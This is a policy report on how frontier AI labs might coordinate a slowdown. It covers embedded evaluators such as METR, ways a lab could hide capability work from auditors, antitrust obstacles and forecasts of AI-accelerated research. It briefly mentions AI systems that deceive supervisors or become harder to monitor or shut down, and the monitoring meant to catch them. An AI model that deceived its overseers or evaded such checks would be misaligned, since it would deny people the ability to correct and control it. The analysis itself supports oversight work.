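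| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months or more | Up to about 5 months | Not estimated |

The estimates are uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because they come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also assumes that every small improvement triggers a wait. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a lab might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

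Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gains even less time, pushing dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because six weeks may use up a good part of a company's commercial lead while making little difference to when the field reaches dangerous capabilities.

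### Embedded evaluators

Labs will accept these sacrifices more readily if they can see that their rivals are making them too. Amodei relies mainly on embedded evaluators to show this. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it shares that information with evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

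EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees started work in Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | METR; also SecureBio and Accenture, with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
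| What they can see | METR can see roughly what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each |
| What they can publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto; the others have narrower rights | Each publishes independently |
| What the lab can hold back | Sensitive details, by requiring redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay |

METR's first assessment under the new access found information that outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's public report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would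 have told readers more than "less than two".

The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, but not the main conclusions about risk. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't block METR's reports. METR can also say when Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depended on it. This safeguard is useful, but a rival lab deciding whether to slow down would want to see the numbers. Another evaluator with the same access could at least confirm them.

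Access doesn't settle every question either. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. If an agreement had set its trigger at a factor of 2, honest people who had seen all the evidence might have disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it.

An evaluator who sits in the office would also miss some kinds of cheating. A lab could run experiments on chips rented through another company, or describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen consider both serious threats to their scheme and say that basic logging and auditing wouldn't be enough to verify a slowdown. With stronger checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported using 20% of its compute for capability research might really be using 26%. They also want false reports to carry legal liability,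 which would give a chief executive a strong reason to find out what the staff are doing.

Outside the labs, cheating is harder to find when training takes less compute. If a model near the frontier can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors have to watch many more data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

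Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't check Anthropic at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with lab employees. It is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

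METR's public criticism of the August report suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the power to make a lab keep a promise, though it can tell the public when a lab breaks one. Amodei's proposed law would partly fix this by making access compulsory and letting the government block training. It would also help if labs used several evaluators whose staff had no personal ties to the lab they were assessing.

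### The political case against a slowdown

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and described existential fears about AI as a hoax. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a compulsory slowdown would need many Republican votes. Another academic, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work on AI safety.

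A serious argument for the rejection is that the benefits of AI look concrete and delaying them harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years.

Whether a delay is justified depends on how large the danger is. About 60 million people die each year. If, very generously, advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a two-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. If the delay also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who believes the danger is a hoax will reject the delay, but someone who accepts even the lower estimates in surveys of AI researchers could reasonably support it.

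Many opponents worry more about China. If American labs slow down by a year and Chinese labs don't, the United States could lose its lead and gain no safety, because the most advanced models would come from companies outside the agreement. An article from the think tank CFR describes Anthropic's plan as an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

Amodei shares the fear that authoritarian states will get there first. He would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, a ban on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection of model weights and action against distillation. These measures could lengthen the American lead, and labs could then use some of that time for safety work. But they could hold back only as long as the lead lasted, and Anthropic's disclosure about cheap training suggests that export controls may be less effective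 than their supporters hope. The controls would still restrict research by limiting compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for it.

Under Lifland's plan, if talks fail, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. They would lose only the part of their lead that they had used up while negotiating. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so there is at least a small opening for talks.

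### Do the leaders just want to stay ahead?

Critics also suspect that leading labs want a slowdown because it would preserve their position. Amodei gave them some support in his September essay, where he promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also proposed his law less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

The design of a slowdown determines whether it protects the leader. If every lab must cut its research by the same proportion, the ranking will probably stay much as it is. A ceiling on capability shrinks the lead, because the leader has to stop while the others catch up. Amodei's waiting period also falls mainly on the leaders, since it applies to models that advance the frontier. The cost of compulsory tests and audits is a bigger concern for small companies.

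Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, proposed a stricter test of the leaders' sincerity. In a thread that Willison quoted on 10 June, six days after Anthropic's paper came out, Howard argued that the lab with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier AI research. Everybody else should have access to it. Howard said that Anthropic was doing the reverse, by using its best model for its own research while trying to stop others from doing the same. (Howard doesn't actually want to slow recursive self-improvement. He would rather open it up to as many people as possible, and his proposal is for those who say they want to slow it.)

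The proposal's great strength is that it would stop the strongest lab from using its lead in AI to gain a bigger one. That lab would also have to be the first to bear the disadvantages of the restraint it recommends to others.

Howard also says that the frontier would stop advancing by definition, but that doesn't follow. A lab in second place could use the best model to build a better one. It would then be the leader and have to stop, but the next lab could overtake it the same way, so the frontier would keep moving. The old leader could also continue its research with its second-best model, so it might not slow down much.

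Wide access creates its own danger, because a model that is good at research may also be good at cyberattacks. The rule also needs someone to decide which model is best. That could be hard, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's top public models were roughly level in November, and a lab's strongest model may be one that outsiders have never seen. Embedded evaluators could help, since they can see models before release.

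Labs are least likely to accept access for everyone, but they could adopt the restriction on the leader without it. Anthropic's waiting period already applies that restriction for 14 days. Howard would keep it for as long as the lab leads.

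## What competition law allows

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had each publicly agreed with him the same day. The subscribers say that this was an illegal deal to slow down, and that it makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

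### How the Sherman Act works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are among the few kinds that courts condemn per se, meaning without hearing any justification.

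Either way, there has to be an agreement. A lab that slows down alone hasn't made one, even if it hopes others will follow, and neither have rivals that merely behave alike. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to give facts that point to an actual agreement, which the subscribers may struggle to do with a few public statements. But a chief executive who proposes a joint slowdown takes a risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. It did so in 2010, when it accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a rival to raise prices.

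Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The subscribers cite "Pacing the Frontier" as an early sign of the deal, and this rule protects most of it because its signatories were asking for government help.

Losing a case can be very expensive, since private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose ten million people pay $240 a year for a subscription, and a court finds that a slowdown made it worth 10% less. Subscribers lose $240 million a year, so the labs owe $720 million for each year of the slowdown. Each lab is liable for the whole sum, so a small lab that joined a large lab's agreement could end up paying for both.

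### Three agreements, from safe to dangerous

If labs exchange a testing method, each can still choose whether to use it and can release whatever it likes. A court would apply the rule of reason, and the labs would probably win because their tests improve and customers lose nothing. The danger is that the labs also share other information, such as when their models will be ready, which could let them all slow down without agreeing to. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

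If the labs agree not to release models that fail a common test, each lab gives up a decision it used to make alone. The agreement will sometimes block the release of a model that customers would have bought, so a plaintiff can argue that it limits output. The labs would reply that it is a product standard. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, because buyers benefit from knowing that a product meets the standard and its makers still compete on everything else.

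The labs have a stronger case under competition law if the threshold is public, an outsider runs the test, any developer can take it, and a failure holds back only the model that failed. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other labs also stop work on similar models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might find a formal agreement of that kind per se illegal. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each lab instead signed a separate contract with the same auditor, although one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.

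An agreement among the labs to halve their research compute would limit every lab, whether or not its models had failed a safety test. It would give customers no standard to rely on and wouldn't make any joint project possible. It looks much like the kind of output limit that the Supreme Court called ordinarily illegal per se in a 1984 case about televised college football.

The labs would still have some arguments. Courts reserve per se treatment for restraints they know well, and agreements about research compute are new to them. The labs could also use the spare chips to serve customers, as in Dean and Larsen's scheme, so sales of existing models might even rise. But customers would wait longer for better models, and the labs would be giving up competition to build them. Even if a judge agreed to consider the labs' justifications, safety might not count as one.

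The legal risk therefore rises the more an agreement limits each lab's independence and the less it concerns a fault in a particular model. Felstead points out that a pause works better if the labs make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but that all of these also help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

A similar flaw affects OpenAI's promise to help a rival that nears AGI first. OpenAI may stop competing whenever it likes, but it also promised to "start assisting" the rival, which the rival would presumably have to agree to. Felstead thinks carrying out the promise could break section 1.

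### Why a safety defence may fail

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and defendants can't escape the Act by arguing that their industry is an exception.

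A lab that defends a slowdown by arguing that racing is too dangerous makes almost the same argument. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the labs. A lab's lawyers could hardly count on that leniency, though.

The labs have a stronger case under the ruling for a common test, because they can defend it as good for competition. Published results would help customers compare models on safety, so the labs would have a reason to compete on it. The labs can't defend a cut in research compute this way, because it gives customers no information.

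### When carmakers cooperated on clean air

Two cases about car exhaust show why enforcers distrust companies that cooperate on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to work together on pollution controls and share the patents for free. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would install a new device before the others.

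The complaint said that in 1961 the carmakers delayed fitting a simple valve for crankcase fumes to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some were willing to. In 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer, the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which allowed it to require exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the 1966 date with their own equipment.

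The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt. The consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. It also stopped potentially useful sharing by barring them from exchanging confidential research on the subject.

The European Commission found something similar in 2021. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills and clean its exhaust better. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and each could be confident that the others wouldn't use it to compete. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed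 the cartel.

In both cases the engineers had good reasons to meet, but the companies used the cooperation to keep any of them from gaining by being cleaner. A company can still gain by doing better than an agreed minimum, but an agreed date or maximum removes that reward. For example, if the labs agreed to introduce a new monitoring system on the same day, the first lab to be ready would have to wait for the slowest.

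The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening for refilling the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop a software platform to control the dose. The labs' equivalents would be shared test formats and monitoring software, which each lab would be free to use as well as it can.

A joint slowdown differs from these cases because it is meant to delay the dangerous product, not the safeguard. But a new model often contains both. For example, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor, so delaying it would also have delayed the improvement in alignment.

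### Existing protections

**Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the government of the venture, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over it can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple damages. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings, but not agreements to limit output. It suits formal ventures better than quick conversations. Schnabel and Crane point out that a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models can't wait for lawyers to draw up a contract.

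A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures. This protection does not cover the companies taking part, so the planned Standards Authority could be better protected than its members. The Authority might not qualify at all if smaller developers have no say in it.

A 2015 law lets banks and other companies share warnings about cyberattacks and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers relevant safety research. But Congress wrote it for ordinary cybersecurity, and a lab would have trouble using it to share evidence that a model deceives its supervisors.

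The law's history suggests that a statement from regulators may not be enough. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. According to Schnabel and Crane, enough doubt remained that Congress passed the exemption in December 2015.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department's answer, called a business review letter, often takes months, and a favourable one doesn't stop customers or states from suing. The department can choose to answer faster. In March 2020, it and the FTC promised to answer health and safety questions about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

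**General guidelines.** In 2000 the two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would normally not challenge. Joint research qualified if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. This would have helped a project between two labs more than one that included every leading lab, and the safety zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, and several other groups asked for specific guidance on AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by November 2026, when antitrust experts were still asking for one.

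Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a federal agency can organise a voluntary agreement between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. It might be the quickest lawful way for labs to slow down together, since it doesn't need a new law, but the administration would have to want a slowdown.

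### Are the White House Accord's meetings legal?

A court would almost certainly judge the signatories' regular meetings under the rule of reason, as long as the companies discuss tests, safeguards and common minimum requirements. The meetings become legally risky if the companies discuss launch dates, prices or research budgets, or agree to punish a member that falls short of those requirements. Competitors that jointly cut off a rival risk a lawsuit for organising a boycott.

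The president's support gives the labs only limited legal protection. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep its price high, and they later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The accord isn't a law either. It makes the current administration unlikely to sue over the meetings, but it doesn't bind the states, private plaintiffs or a later administration.

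The companies can reduce the risk by having an antitrust lawyer present at their meetings, publishing the agenda and the resulting standards, and letting each company decide for itself when to release a model.

### Who wants an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". They were partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI can compare safeguards with its rivals today with little antitrust risk, but Amodei also wanted the labs to agree to limit the rate of progress.

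Schnabel and Crane argue that legal doubt already prevents useful work. They describe company lawyers who won't let technical staff contact their counterparts at other labs. The problem can be worse for start-ups, which have less money for legal reviews. They also mention a plan that a single lab can't carry out. A lab might release a powerful model only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies can't distil it. This is pointless if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, but an agreement between the labs to limit their releases could be illegal per se. (Schnabel and Crane's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, helped shape the bill they support.)

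Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is much more skeptical. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks such companies want barriers that protect them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

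Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines as a commissioner in 2024, so he isn't hostile to guidance as such. But he seems to think the market for AI models is working. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) quotes him as saying in August that competition between model developers is "pretty ferocious". He worries more about the supply of chips and power. To someone who sees frequent releases as proof of healthy competition, an agreement to release models less often looks like the harm antitrust law is supposed to prevent.

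Other officials and commentators agree with him. The Trump administration has called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but also suggests how the labs could hold safety talks without an exemption.

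The suspicion is reasonable, but more so for some exemptions than others. Letting labs share warnings about dangerous models does little to keep out a start-up, especially if the start-up can receive the warnings too, but letting the leading labs agree on everyone's pace of development could do a great deal to keep it out.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrow exemption on 23 July 2026, with a matching bill in the House. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists six risks:

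- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or people lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI becomes much harder to monitor, restrict or shut down.
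- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Outsiders gain unauthorised access to AI, and this creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries.

Companies could exchange information and assistance, including staff and software, to deal with any of these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, provided they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They wouldn't need the department's approval.

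Ten days before introducing the bill, Schiff and Banks proposed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July, allowed companies to exchange information to coordinate a delay. The later bill explicitly allows them to "enter into agreements" to delay, which leaves much less doubt about whether a pause would be legal.

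Companies could still be sued, because the exemption only gives them a defence that they would have to prove in court. They would need to show that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. That could be hard for a slowdown, since a plaintiff would surely quote Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Even if the companies proved their case, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. It might argue, for example, that a pause would let Chinese developers catch up.

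The bill leaves out many harms that labs test for, such as sycophancy, bias and bad advice to vulnerable users, unless they lead to one of the six risks. It doesn't allow companies to exchange prices or costs while sharing information. It also can't protect them from European law, or from lawsuits over harm their models cause.

Another weakness of the bill is that it would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department from the public. Several of the world's most powerful companies could then agree to hold back a technology without telling the people affected. Some details should stay secret, such as an unfixed flaw that an attacker could use, but the bill would be better if it required the companies to publish at least the existence, length and general purpose of any delay.

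| | Exchanging a testing method | Holding back models that fail a common test | Halving research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research law | Protected within a joint venture | Not protected | Not protected |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Protected only for cyber threats | Not protected | Not protected |
| Business review letter | Available, but usually slow | Available, but the answer is uncertain | A favourable answer is unlikely |
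| Banks–Schiff bill, if passed | Protected for the six risks | Protected for the six risks, after notice | Protected only if the labs can prove that reducing those risks is essentially the sole purpose |

The bill has broad support, from Google to the conservative Heritage Foundation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Its sponsors present it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and hardly mention that it would also allow a pause. This emphasis may have helped the bill gain support before Amodei's essay, but it may also have made the bill harder to defend afterwards.

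*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption does not appear to have become law. Congress was still debating the bill's contents on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

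### Exemption or guidance?

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether labs need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published the answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

Opponents of an exemption think the rule of reason is already enough to separate honest safety work from collusion. One pointed to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another conceded that legal fears might discourage useful cooperation but thought it could happen through a standards organisation under existing law. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the labs have shown they lack the right incentives.

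At least one respondent thought that explicit coordination needs an exemption or guidance. Another, who preferred guidance, doubted the claims made for the rule of reason. This respondent argued that under the *Professional Engineers* ruling, courts and agencies may not be allowed to weigh a gain in safety against a loss of competition at all. The respondent added that if judges started doing so, companies would soon ask them to consider other social goals too.

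Agency guidance seems enough to let labs exchange tests, since doing so is probably already legal and the main obstacle is lawyers' caution. Guidance isn't enough for a pause, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't change Supreme Court precedent or stop customers from suing. As Felstead notes, a law requiring labs to stop at a certain threshold would solve the problem more cleanly than an exemption, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's proposed speed limits would have this advantage.

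### European law

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike American law, Article 101 has an exception for agreements that improve products or advance technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it.

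Labs could therefore defend a common safety test by showing that it makes models better for customers and that no milder measure would work. They would have trouble showing that no milder measure would work if every leading lab agreed to pause. EU law automatically exempts joint research between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably exceed that limit. All three sell in Europe, so an American exemption would not be enough to protect them.

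### Obstacle or excuse?

The best evidence that competition law actually prevents some cooperation concerns distillation. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The labs lose money when a rival copies their models, so lack of interest can't explain their silence. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, but it is hard to see why else they would avoid the subject.

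Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and they reached the contract stage on a second deal before dropping it. A lab doesn't need an antitrust waiver to publish a safety method, reserve its own compute for safety, admit evaluators or disclose an incident. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane themselves list competitive pressure and personal rivalries among the things that keep labs from cooperating.

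Nobody can measure how much cooperation competition law prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that most of the harm is in projects that companies shrink, delay or abandon before anyone hears of them. This makes the harm easy to overlook, but it also lets a lab that doesn't want to share use the law as an excuse.

Competition law is a real obstacle to an agreed slowdown, and a careful lawyer would probably advise a lab not to sign a binding pause under current law, even if its chief executive sincerely wanted one. But changing the law wouldn't make the labs trust each other or make any of them willing to give up a lead. It would mainly show which labs had meant what they said. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, which supports the Banks–Schiff bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

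The labs could find out what the law allows before Congress acts by writing a common safety test, with public thresholds and an outside tester, and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. If the department approved, the labs would have little reason to wait, and if it refused, Congress would know what the law was preventing.

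## How much time there is, and what fits into it

A business review letter can take months, and a new law usually takes longer. Whether either comes in time depends on how soon AI systems take over the work of building their successors.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

The best public evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

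METR's public analysis relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

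METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid speeding up rivals. The labs would need that evidence to agree on how little time they have.

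### Anthropic's own threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that to meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

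Anthropic said its decision was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's whole research effort. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

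Forecasts make sense because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, and METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe.

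Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, looking for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### When AI could do all the research

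Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
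2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Progress at two to three times the old rate then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff informally report about twelvefold.

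If better models keep increasing this speed-up, progress could compound. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a similar forecast from Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. His forecast assumes the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, which seems optimistic.

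A more sceptical forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a median of three years until human-level general AI. It starts from METR's measure of the longest tasks models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Task length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. A lab can raise that share fiftyfold, from 1% to 50%, but it can't do so again. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration, though growth could still slow.

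Experiments could be a tighter limit. Cotra's second step assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce chips. If every idea needs a large test run, then with ten times as many ideas, most of the extra ones would just wait to be tested. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data from four labs. They found that labour can substitute for compute in one version of their model, but that the two have to grow together in the other.

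Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Thomas Kwa of METR infers in a note that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. One reader of the note replied that faster coding lets people test more ideas without making good ideas more common.

The longest estimate used here is that AI might match people at research projects lasting months "in under a decade" if trends hold. It comes from METR's 2025 pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which predates the 2026 acceleration, so 2035 is better treated as a late date than as a central forecast.

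### How long cooperation takes

Amodei's essay came out on 12 September 2026, and 17 days later the companies signed the White House Accord, a two-page document with no thresholds or penalties. They took another 65 days to agree on its first deadlines, and they have until 31 January, four months after signing, to write their internal standards.

Laws take longer. A California senator introduced the state's first major frontier AI safety bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill's introduction. In Congress, the best-known early bill to protect companies that share cyber warnings appeared in November 2011, and a law followed about four years later, in December 2015. The AI exemption that Banks and Schiff proposed did not appear to have passed almost five months after they first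 proposed it.

No group of frontier labs has yet agreed on a common pace, but nuclear testing offers a comparison. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, and by November the United States and Britain had stopped too, without a treaty or inspections. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A treaty came in August 1963, almost five years after talks began. It left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. Secret training runs on rented chips would be similarly hard to detect.

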